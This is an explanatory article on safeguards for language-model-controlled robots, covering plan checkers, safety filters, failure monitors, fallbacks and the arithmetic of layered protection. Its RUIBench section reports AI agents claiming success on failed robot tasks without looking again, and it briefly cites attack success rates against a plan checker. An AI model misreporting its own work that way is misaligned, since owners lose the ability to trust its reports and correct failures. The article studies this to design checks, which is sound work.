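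RoboGuard's miss rate was 2.3% in its designers' study and 39% in Obi and colleagues' study, mainly because the two used different kinds of requests. The designers tested openly harmful requests, while Obi and colleagues included commands whose danger depended on details the robot didn't have. A miss rate for RoboGuard or any other checker is therefore meaningless without a description of the unsafe plans used in the test.

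The two studies also report different false rejection rates for RoboGuard. It allowed every safe task in the study by Ravichandran and colleagues but refused 25% of the safe commands in the SafeGate study. However, Ravichandran and colleagues used only ten safe tasks, and allowing all ten is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 26%.

In a trial on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. The requests were five wordings of each of seven tasks, so they provide less evidence than 35 different tasks would.

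RoboGuard also depends on how well its language model writes the rules. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped that model from reasoning step by step but left the formal part of the system unchanged, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

### When a language model writes the formal model

SAGE's rules come from engineers. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) instead tested having a language model write everything the verifier needs. The model translated each plan into a small state machine and its goal into temporal logic, and standard software then checked whether the plan reached the goal. The plans were for text puzzles from the PlanBench benchmark, with no robot involved.

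With GPT-5, this method achieved an F1 score of 96.3%. F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of passed plans that are valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that pass:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A checker can get a good F1 score and still miss invalid plans. About 58% of the plans in this test were valid, so a program that passed every plan, including all the invalid ones, would have an F1 score of 73%.

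Ramani and colleagues also asked each model to judge the plans directly, without any formal verification. Their published figures imply these error rates:

| Model and method | Invalid plans passed | Valid plans refused | Plans with no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal verification | 40% | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 3% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5, formal verification | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
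| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% |

The two error rates for formal verification exclude plans that got no result, usually because the model had made a mistake in the verifier's language. If the robot treated those plans as rejected, formal verification with GPT-5 would reject about 13% of valid plans. Direct judgement was more accurate for both models. With GPT-5, it had an F1 score of 99.65% and took 15 seconds per plan, compared with 47 seconds for formal verification.

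Formal verification did worse because the verifier depends on the model's translation of the plan. Ramani and colleagues found that in some cases GPT-5's translation passed verification without fully matching the original plan's intent.

Formal verification is valued because it provides a guarantee, which a language model's opinion doesn't. But the guarantee covers only the formal description that GPT-5 wrote. It becomes more useful if engineers write and test the description of the robot's actions once, leaving the language model to translate only the instruction.

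Older evidence can also go out of date quickly. GPT-4 approved most of the invalid plans in the earlier block-stacking experiment, but GPT-5, judging directly, made hardly any such mistakes on these puzzles. The puzzles describe everything that matters in words, however, while a robot has to work out from its cameras where the child is.

### Logic or language-model review

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) combines temporal logic with a language model's review of the plan. The system translates the task into a logical formula, extracts the facts that the formula mentions and gives them to the language model. The model reviews the plan in small groups of actions, deciding whether to keep, move or remove each action and whether to add any that are missing. No automaton checks the plan against the formula, so the logic only guides the language model's review.

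The tests compared the system's plans with reference plans for household tasks from VirtualHome. The similarity of two plans is the length of the longest sequence of actions that both contain in the same order, divided by the length of the longer plan. Other tests removed the system's parts one at a time to show what each contributed.

| Version | Similarity to the reference plan | Order errors per plan |
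|---|---|---|
| Logic translation without review | 0.0717 | 16.48 |
| Review without logic translation | 0.178 | 9.80 |
| Both | 0.183 | 9.47 |

The figures for logic without review are identical to those for the original, unchecked plans from a model with 1 billion parameters. The review alone produced about 95% of the improvement on both measures. The table doesn't support the claim by Grigorev and colleagues that the logic is critical and that their results clearly demonstrate its value, though they acknowledge that its effect is limited. A difference of 0.005 in similarity could easily come from chance or from a few more words in the prompt.

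The size of the reviewing model mattered more than the logic. With the full system, similarity was 0.098 when the 1-billion-parameter model reviewed the plans and 0.183 when Claude did.

Neither score measures whether a robot could complete the task, because a plan can differ from the reference and still work. The count of order errors compares each plan with the reference position by position, so leaving out the first action of a six-step tea plan would put all five remaining actions in the wrong position. Even the best version left out about ten of the reference plan's actions on average, so these plans need further checks before a robot runs them.

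This result applies to logic as a hint. It doesn't show that enforcing a formula, as SELP does, is useless.

### Feedback or more attempts

When a checker rejects a plan and the next one succeeds, the checker may have picked a good plan from several, its error message may have helped the planner, or the planner may have been lucky the second time. A tester can separate these explanations by giving the planner the same number of attempts with and without error messages, and using the same checker to choose among the results.

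*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design, using reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When the model writes a word such as "wait", the software pauses it, has it state its current plan and sends that plan to a formal verifier. If the plan is valid, the software stops the model and uses the plan. If the plan breaks a rule, the software sends the model an explanation and lets it continue.

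The tests used 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, and three sizes of an older model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The last row of the table is calculated from the success rates for one attempt, and the other rows are the paper's results.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no help | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stop at the first valid plan | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
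| Stop at the first valid plan and explain errors during reasoning | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| Explain errors after each complete plan, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| Both kinds of explanation | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |
| Three independent attempts with a perfect checker | 28.1% | 90.8% | 99.5% |

Stopping early helps because models sometimes find a valid plan and then abandon it. This added 5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 6 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Explaining errors, and asking for a new approach after repeated errors, added another 18 points for the 14-billion model and 5 for the 32-billion model. The smallest model gained little from explanations, probably because it couldn't act on them.

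These gains are hard to credit to the explanations alone. As the calculated row shows, three unaided attempts would do as well as the complete system or better if they were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a model that fails a hard puzzle once is likely to fail it again. But Xu and colleagues did not measure repeated attempts without explanations, so their results can't show how much the explanations add.

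The same problem affects their household results. In VirtualHome, the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 20% to 59% with checks during reasoning, and to 69% when it also received feedback after complete plans. With both, it generated 6.4 times as much text as in a single attempt. Six independent attempts would generate roughly as much text, and at least one would succeed 74% of the time. This comparison is again too generous to plain repetition, but a feedback system should still have to beat repetition in a test.

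"Success" here means that the verifier accepted the plan, so the same program guided the model and scored its plans. This does little harm in a puzzle whose rules are complete by definition. In a home, the score would not reflect a danger that the verifier's rules left out. Xu and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real robot arm but reported no success rate for it.

A conventional planning program called Fast Downward solved all 500 puzzles. Engineers who already have a complete formal description of the task may not need a language model to write the plan. VirtualHome has a verifier but no ready-made planner of this kind, which makes it a better case for checking a language model's plans.

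### Training or checking

Developers can also train the planner on the task, which may leave fewer errors for a check to catch. Wu and colleagues tested SELP with and without training on example plans, and with and without the mechanism that blocks forbidden actions. The planner was Llama 2, an old model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the planner completed without breaking a rule.

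| Version | Drone | Robot arm sorting blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Training only | 80.8% | 69.6% |
| Blocking only | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| Both | 95.2% | 93.6% |

Whichever method a tester added first, training or blocking, would look like the main cause of SELP's success. Blocking still removed at least three-quarters of the failures that remained after training. It also made flights take 7.6% longer, because some of the faster routes broke a rule.

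*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a checker's feedback added little once a language model had been trained. The model describes a problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning, and a program called Fast Downward searches for a plan. Training an 8-billion-parameter model raised the share of descriptions that Fast Downward could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%. Sending error messages back to the trained model, for up to five rounds of repair, raised it only to 80.7%. The test had 1,000 problems, so a gain that small could be chance.

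The difference is probably due to how each system handles errors. SELP makes the forbidden action impossible, whereas Jiang and colleagues' system explains the error and relies on the model to correct it. An error message also can't help if the description is solvable but wrong, because Fast Downward will find a plan and report no error.

Leaving the search to Fast Downward helped the trained small model outperform much newer models that wrote the plans themselves. On parcel-delivery puzzles, the small model and Fast Downward together succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 56.1% for Claude 4.6 and 42.3% for GPT-5.2. On air-travel puzzles, they led Claude 4.6 by only about one point, 99.0% to 97.9%. The comparison favours the small model because the newer models had no training on the puzzles and no planning program. All of the puzzles were presented as text.

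## Limiting movement and detecting failure while the robot acts

Even after a plan passes every check, the vision-language-action model can still generate unsafe movements. The robot may follow the agreed route along the far wall and then swing the cup over the child's head as it reaches for the side table. Two kinds of safeguard work while the robot moves. Safety filters correct commands, and runtime monitors check for signs of failure.

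### How a safety filter works

Engineers describe the safe region with a function h, which is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For an arm that must stay at least 10 cm from a person's hand, the simplest choice is

h = distance to the hand − 0.10 m

A filter that acted only when h reached zero would be too late, because a moving arm can't stop instantly. The usual remedy is a control barrier function, which also limits how fast h may fall:

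rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the hand, h is large and the condition allows it to fall quickly. Near the edge, h can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. If h starts positive and the robot obeys this condition at every moment, h never becomes negative.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the model's own:

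minimise (command − model's command)², subject to the condition on h

If the model's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose the hand is still, α is 2 per second, and the model's command would move the arm towards the hand at 0.5 metres per second. Since h falls at the arm's speed, the condition becomes speed ≤ 2 × h.

| Distance to the hand | h | Fastest permitted approach | Speed after filtering |
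|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 35 cm | 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 12 cm | 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does not change the arm's motion until the arm is 35 cm from the hand. After that, the arm's remaining distance to the 10 cm limit halves every 0.35 seconds, so it approaches the limit more and more slowly without crossing it.

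In three dimensions, the filter can slow the arm's approach to the hand without changing the rest of its movement. If the model commands 0.4 m/s towards the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, then at a distance of 20 cm the filter cuts the speed towards the hand to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The arm moves past the hand instead of stopping in front of it.

### What the guarantee assumes

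The mathematical proof that h stays positive applies to the distances and movements in the filter's calculations. It applies to the real hand only if four things are right.

The measured positions must be correct. If the camera measures the hand as 12 cm farther away than it is, the arm touches the hand while the filter still calculates a 12 cm gap. By then, the filter would at least have slowed the arm to 4 cm per second.

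The filter also needs a correct model of how things move. The example assumed a still hand. If the hand moves towards the arm at 0.3 m/s and the filter doesn't account for this, the two touch about one second after the filter starts to slow the arm, even though the arm is backing away by then. If the filter is given the hand's speed, it can subtract that from the permitted approach speed. It would then stop the arm 25 cm from the hand and make it retreat if the hand came any closer.

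The arm must be able to brake as hard as the filter requires. In this example, it has to slow down at a rate of α times its speed, which is 1 m/s² at first. With α = 10, the filter doesn't start slowing the arm until the gap is 15 cm, and the arm must then brake at 5 m/s². An arm that can brake at only 2 m/s² would overshoot the limit by 1.25 cm. A larger α lets the robot work closer to people at full speed but requires motors that can brake harder.

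Finally, the data must arrive in time. If the filter receives the hand's position 0.2 seconds late and the hand moves at 0.5 m/s, the hand can be 10 cm closer than the filter assumes, which uses up the whole margin.

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, combines delay and braking in one formula for a mobile robot:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + margin

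His example is a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s, reacts after 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs 0.95 m to stop. If a pallet blocks the camera's view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor, it shouldn't move that fast, however confident the model is.

There must also be at least one permitted command. If hands approach from both sides, every movement may break the condition for one of them, and the optimisation then has no solution.

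### Filters around vision-language-action models

A filter needs to know which objects to avoid and which one the robot is meant to touch.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a system called AEGIS. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of 3D points. The software encloses the points in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another, and uses the distance between them as h. The filter then corrects the robot-control model's commands 20 times a second, with α set to 10.

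In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), Park, Zhang and colleagues get the same information from the vision-language-action model itself. Such a model contains many attention heads, small components that weight some parts of an image more heavily than others. In the model they tested, one head consistently gave the most weight to the object the robot was about to grasp. Their filter reads that head at every step, treats all other objects as obstacles and tracks them as they move. If no object stands out clearly, it treats the whole scene as an obstacle.

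Both groups tested their filters on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with everyday objects placed in the robot's way, and used Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model to control the arm. Park and colleagues added obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds during the task. They also tested a filter that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The figures below are averages over four groups of tasks.

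| Filter and obstacles | Attempts with a collision, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, still obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Attention-guided, still obstacles | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% |
| Position fixed at the start, still obstacles | 82.3% → 20.8% | 56.4% → 70.4% |
| Attention-guided, moving obstacles | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
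| Position fixed at the start, moving obstacles | 76.3% → 70.8% | 69.4% → 63.5% |

When the obstacles were still, both filters prevented about two-thirds of the collisions and raised the success rate. Hu and colleagues explain that a robot without a filter often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides or blocks the object the robot needs. When the obstacles moved, the filter that never updated its information was almost useless.

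The success rates include attempts with a collision. Park and colleagues also report safe success, which excludes those attempts. It rose from 15.8% to 56.8% with stationary obstacles and from 21.4% to 55.8% with moving ones. Hu and colleagues don't report safe success, but given their success and collision rates, it was at most 17.1% without AEGIS and at least 36.4% with it, so the filter at least doubled it.

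The averages combine tasks with very different results. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for eight of the scenarios, in which AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of attempts, depending on the scenario. The paper's own method applies the safety rules while the model is generating a movement, instead of correcting the movement afterwards. Across these eight scenarios, it avoided collisions in 84% of attempts, compared with 75% for AEGIS, but took about 50% more steps.

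Long tasks benefited least. On the longest group, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with AEGIS and from 56.3% to 43.2% with the attention-guided filter. Hu and colleagues say the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the model behaves erratically. The safeguard therefore causes the same kind of drift that is a problem in imitation learning.

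The delays of the two systems aren't directly comparable. The AEGIS filter takes 0.36 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle, but that excludes the slow vision-language model that identifies the obstacle at the start. The attention-guided system takes 49.3 milliseconds, mostly to locate and track objects, which barely fits within its 50-millisecond step on a workstation with two high-end graphics processors. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm in 50 milliseconds.

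### Why collisions remain

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle, but the robot collided in 31% of attempts. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses it. Hu and colleagues found that the vision model sometimes named or located the wrong object. To remove stray measurements, their software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the point cloud, which can cut off part of the obstacle, such as a handle.

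The filter from Park and colleagues uses a simplified separation condition, which they describe as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

Both filters protect only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. So can an object in the gripper, because it extends the robot's reach. *VLPSA* (2026) notes that obstacles along the carrying route are especially hard for gripper-only filters, which would have to protect the shape of the held object throughout the movement. For the tea robot, the filter could keep the fingers 10 cm from the child but let the cup come much closer. Enclosing a large or hollow object in one ellipsoid, on the other hand, rules out so much space that few permitted movements remain.

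These tests measured contact with objects such as milk cartons, so we can't use them to estimate how often a filtered robot would hurt someone. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real robot arm, where it avoided obstacles that the unfiltered model hit, but they present the comparison as a video without collision rates.

When engineers can't write down a formula for h, they can train a model to estimate the danger. In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained such a "critic" on recorded movements, including collisions. If it predicts moderate risk, the software makes a small correction, and if it predicts high risk, a separate recovery policy takes over. On a simulated arm that had to reach past an obstacle, the collision rate fell from 70% to 0% over 100 attempts, and every attempt still succeeded. In a large simulated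 maze, it fell only from 65% to 41%. There is no proof that a learned critic will keep a robot safe, and even with no collisions in 100 attempts, the true collision rate could be as high as 3%.

### When a visual verdict goes out of date

Another system called AEGIS, published in August 2026 and unrelated to the one above, deals with outdated information. A vision-language model may need a large fraction of a second or longer to decide whether something in the workspace is a person. By the time the robot acts on the answer "no person", a hand may have appeared.

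The second AEGIS therefore makes the safety distance depend on how old the answer is. Just after the answer "no person", the robot can pass fairly close. As the answer ages, the software moves its estimate of the chance that a person is there back towards a cautious default:

chance of a person = default + (chance after the last answer − default) × e^(−age ÷ T)

The constant T sets how quickly an answer loses its value. As an invented example, suppose the chance is 10% just after the answer, the default is 80%, T is one second, and the safety distance is 5 cm plus 25 cm times the chance. The robot keeps 7.5 cm away at first, 19 cm after one second and 24 cm after three. If it always assumed a person was present, it would keep 30 cm away from every teapot. If it trusted the last answer completely, it would keep the short distance until the next answer arrived.

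### Three ways to detect failure

A filter can't detect whether the robot is doing the task correctly, so it would let the robot set the tea down gently on the wrong table. Monitors check for such failures during the task.

Some monitors read the model's internal features, the numbers it computes between the camera image and the movement. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, VLA-TuG. At each step, a small neural network combines 6,144 of these numbers with information from earlier steps to produce a failure score. A second output predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress, so that the robot can choose a suitable response. The detector takes less than a millisecond per step.

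To train VLA-TuG, people marked the moment of failure in recorded attempts. The network learned from the steps before that moment, because later steps show a cup that has already dropped rather than what leads up to the drop. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG did up to 30% better than the best competing learned detector on a combined measure of early detection.

Using the task model's internal features to detect failures may also make a second large model unnecessary. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj (2026) found that simple detectors reading the features of π0.5 matched or outperformed monitors that use a separate vision-language model. But such a detector may miss the same problems the task model misses.

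A second approach checks whether the model's plans stay consistent. One model described in *FailureSpot* (2026) plans 50 movements at a time. The robot carries out the first five, and then the model plans again, so the old and new plans overlap by 45 movements. If the old plan moves the robot's hand to a cup's handle and the new one moves it to the rim, the model's uncertainty is probably high. This check needs no examples of failure, but it can't detect the error when a robot keeps heading for the wrong cup. It also doesn't work for models that plan only one movement at a time.

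The third approach measures novelty, or how much the current situation differs from the training data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a novelty score with a consistency check because they detect different problems. A new tablecloth can raise the novelty score without affecting the task, and a robot can fumble a familiar cup in a familiar kitchen, where the score would be low. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes earlier detectors that also combine signals, including FIPER, which uses novelty and the spread of the model's possible actions, and Sentinel, which uses consistency and a vision-language model's assessment of the robot's progress.

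Simpler signals can also work. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether motor commands alone can be used to detect failure in three simulated robot models. It scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. The number of speed-limit violations scored only 0.41 to 0.69, but the number of times a joint reversed direction scored 0.79 to 0.93, probably because a failing robot often moves back and forth.

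Speed limits are still useful because they soften collisions, whether or not they predict failure. Gupta also calculated both scores over whole attempts, so the results don't show whether reversals would have given a warning in time. Park and colleagues looked for early signs of failure in 80 long simulated tasks. They measured how much weight their chosen attention head gave to the target object within the first third of each attempt, and this separated successes from failures with a score of 0.89.

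Most of these monitors learn to predict task failure, not danger, so they have no reason to raise an alarm during an unsafe success.

### Late alarms, false alarms and missed failures

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures, and catches them earlier, but also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. The table illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers for 1,000 deliveries, of which 100 would fail.

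| Threshold | Failures caught in time | Caught too late | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 6 | 4 | 180 | 35% |
| Medium | 70 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 65% |
| High | 40 | 20 | 40 | 9 | 87% |

If a false alarm wastes ten seconds and a failure can scald someone, the low threshold is better. The best threshold may be different for a warehouse robot that drops socks. As with plan checks, a larger share of alarms will be false once the robot improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 deliveries would fail, about 85% of the alarms at the medium threshold would be false.

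Engineers often set the threshold by running the monitor on successful attempts and choosing a value that few of them cross. *FailureSpot* lets this value vary over a task, since scores may naturally rise during a difficult grasp. Setting the threshold from successful attempts limits false alarms, but it doesn't show how many failures the monitor would miss, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would pass.

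Podolinsky and colleagues set both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. They use recorded successes and failures to find detector thresholds that meet both limits with high probability. If no such threshold exists, the engineers need a better detector or looser limits. When the method found one, both limits held in every run, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for other detectors. On tasks outside the calibration data, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the others. A buyer should therefore ask for the threshold to be tested on the tasks the robot will actually do.

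An alarm must also leave the robot enough time to stop. Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as early if it comes no later than the moment of failure. But an arm that moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.35 seconds to stop. An alarm 0.2 seconds before the cup hits the child would count as early under their definition, but the arm could not stop before the collision.

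### When the robot wrongly reports success

Sometimes nothing raises an alarm. In what Or calls a "silent failure", a robot keeps acting confidently on a wrong picture of the world. This is particularly awkward when the robot fails and then reports success, because its owner has no reason to check.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Two leading AI agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, controlled simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as building a house from a picture or finding a fake coin with a balance. Each agent decided for itself when it had finished, and a separate program scored the result without showing the agent the score.

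| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts that ended in a claim of success | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| Claims of success that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without looking again | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The first two rows count the same false claims of success, one as a share of failures and the other as a share of all claims of success. When Claude Code failed, it usually said it had succeeded, but about three-quarters of all its claims of success were true. The first figure shows how rarely an agent admits failure, but an owner who hears "done" needs the second. In the formula for recovery, a failure that the robot reports as a success has no chance of being detected, so the robot never tries to repair it.

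The fresh judge was a model that saw only the final images the agent had already received. For Codex, it was the same underlying model, restarted without the task history. The agent therefore usually had the evidence of failure but didn't use it. In a trial on a real arm, Claude Code's program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them and reported the task complete.

This suggests a safeguard that takes little extra work. Before the robot reports success, it takes new images and has a fresh judge compare them with the instruction. If the judge never rejected a real success and did as well across all 30 tasks as in the 23 where Bai and colleagues tested it, the share of false claims would fall from 26.0% to about 9% for Claude Code and from 21.8% to about 5% for Codex. In practice, the judge would also reject some real successes, and the images wouldn't show everything,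 such as whether the tea is still hot.

Checking each action helped less. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement, which agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. When the agent received the results, the share of failures it claimed as successes fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. This is a difference of one attempt, because 16 of the 60 attempts in each version failed. Automatic retries corrected only 2 of 32 failed grasps or placements. A robot can carry out every action properly and still build the wrong house, so it has to check the final result against the instruction.

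### Choosing what to do after an alarm

An alarm protects people only if the robot's response, called a fallback, leaves them safer. The common fallbacks are to slow down, stop, retreat or call a person for help, and each can make some situations more dangerous.

| Fallback | When it helps | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The robot needs more time to see or react | The danger grows with time, as when a cup is slipping from the gripper |
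| Stop | The robot can hold its position without harming anyone | It is pressing on someone, holding hot tea over a child or blocking an exit |
| Retreat | The robot knows that the way back is clear | Someone has moved in behind it, or its cameras have failed |
| Call a person | The robot can wait safely for an answer | Harm would occur before the person could respond |

Slowing down is often enough when the problem is uncertainty. In Or's warehouse example, reducing speed from 1.2 to 1.0 m/s shortens the stopping distance from 0.95 to 0.76 m, which fits within the 0.8 m of reliably clear floor. But a slower robot spends longer beside the child on each trip.

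Stopping is the usual last resort. The filter by Park and colleagues halts the arm when it can't find a permitted command. But a halted arm can still be in a moving person's way, and if it has trapped someone's finger against the table, locking the joints keeps the finger trapped. The arm should open its gripper or back off slightly instead. A balancing robot has to keep its motors powered to stay upright.

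The path a robot has just taken may no longer be safe to retreat along, because a child may have crawled onto it since the robot passed. If a failed camera triggered the alarm, the robot would also be reversing blind, so the fallback shouldn't depend on the part that has just failed.

A remote operator can judge situations that the software can't interpret, but often too slowly to prevent an injury. The robot therefore has to reach a safe state before it waits for help. The operator may also see the room only through the robot's cameras, and would then miss a child the cameras can't see.

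The right response to an alarm can change from one second to the next. If the alarm sounds before the tea robot has lifted the cup, the robot can simply stop. If it is pouring, it should first tilt the kettle back. If it is carrying the tea, it should put the cup down safely before calling for help. Engineers have to prepare a response for each stage and test it, including with false alarms, because an unnecessary emergency stop can spill the tea during a delivery that was going well.

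## Calculating what gets through all the layers

The tea robot can have a plan check, a safety filter and a laser scanner, and each will miss some dangers. How much harm gets past all three depends on how they are arranged and whether they miss the same dangers.

### Multiplying misses or multiplying successes

Suppose the robot is about to carry the tea across the child's rug. The plan check can reject the route, the filter can keep the cup a metre from the child, and the scanner can stop the robot. Any one of them is enough to prevent a scald, so the danger gets through only if all three miss it. If they miss independently, their miss rates multiply:

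share of dangers let through = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

With miss rates of 10% each, 0.1% of dangers get through.

The parts inside a single safeguard are arranged differently. For the scanner to stop the robot, the sensor must register the child, the controller must send the stop signal, and the brakes must hold. Here the success rates multiply:

chance that the safeguard works = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

The table compares the two arrangements for components that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another.

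| Components | Failures if any one can prevent the harm | Failures if every one must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

Most real systems combine the two. If each of the scanner's three parts works 99% of the time, the scanner fails about 3% of the time. Two such safeguards that share no parts would both fail about 0.09% of the time.

Engineers can tell which formula applies by imagining that one component fails while the others work. They multiply the miss rates if the other components would still prevent the harm, and the success rates if the harm would happen anyway.

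### Three layers that must all work

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. One layer checks that the plan follows the caregiver's instruction and the home's rules. Another checks that the robot is certified to work in its surroundings, and the last prevents collisions and excessive force. The paper gives illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, whose product is 0.79.

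Multiplying the success rates is correct here because, in the paper, the system counts as safe only if all three layers work. Each layer guards against a different danger. For example, a force limit can't stop the robot from entering a room during a resident's rest period. If each layer could prevent the same harm on its own, the same figures would give a miss rate of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.04%, instead of a failure rate of 21%. A manufacturer that advertises "three layers of protection" could mean either arrangement.

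The arrangement also determines whether a strong layer can make up for a weak one. It can where any one layer is enough to prevent the harm. But the care robot needs its check of its surroundings to work, so if that check works only 75% of the time, the whole system can't be safe more than 75% of the time, however good the other layers are.

The product assumes that failures are independent. Bensalem and colleagues also give four values that don't rely on this assumption, but not all of them are right.

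| Value | Claim in the paper | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.770 | The lowest possible value, given only the three success rates | Correct |
| 0.830 | A better lower bound, if each pair of layers fails together 2% of the time | Wrong, because it is an upper bound |
| 0.826 | The exact value, if all three also fail together 0.4% of the time | Correct for these inputs |
| 0.857 | The exact value, from each layer's success rate when the earlier layers have worked | Correct formula, but the inputs conflict with the 2% |

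The layers' failure rates are 5%, 10% and 8%, which add up to 23%. If no two layers ever fail together, the system is unsafe 23% of the time and safe 77% of the time. If they sometimes do, the sum counts those cases more than once. Subtracting 2% for each of the three pairs gives 17%, but this leaves out the cases in which all three layers fail. Adding back the 0.4% for those cases gives the true figure of 17.4%. The system is therefore safe 82.6% of the time, so the 0.830 is too high to be a lower bound. With the same pairwise figures, the correct lower bound is 0.81.

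The last value is correct only if the second layer succeeds 94% of the time when the first has worked. In that case, the layers would fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%, so the two "exact" values can't both describe the same robot.

Bensalem and colleagues also warn that the real risk rises when layers fail together more often. This is correct for safeguards that back each other up. In this arrangement, however, the risk falls if each layer's own failure rate stays the same, because overlapping failures leave more occasions on which nothing fails.

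### When one cause defeats every safeguard

Return to the three safeguards around the tea, each with a miss rate of 10%. Suppose they all take the child's position from one camera, and low sun blinds it in 5% of the situations in which the child is in danger. All three then miss. To have a miss rate of 10% overall, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining situations. In total,

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 0.0501

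About 5% of dangers get through, 50 times as many as with independent safeguards. A tester who examined each safeguard separately would find that each one misses 10% of dangers, and would see no sign of the problem.

The next table shows the share of dangers let through for other numbers of safeguards, each still missing 10% on its own.

| Dangers in which a shared cause defeats all safeguards | Two safeguards | Three safeguards | Ten safeguards |
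|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Once a shared cause accounts for most of the failures that get through, adding more safeguards of the same kind achieves almost nothing. The tea robot in the earlier example would injure 1.46 people a year without safeguards. Three independent safeguards would reduce that to 0.0015, but three that share a camera would reduce it only to 0.073, well above the limit of 0.01. The robot would stay within the limit only if the shared cause defeated all three safeguards in at most 0.6% of dangerous situations.

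The calculation should use the share of dangerous situations in which the camera is blind, rather than the share of time. A robot that also steers by this camera is more likely to approach a child when the camera is blind. If the camera is blind 1% of the time and danger is ten times as likely during that time, it is blind in about 9% of dangerous situations.

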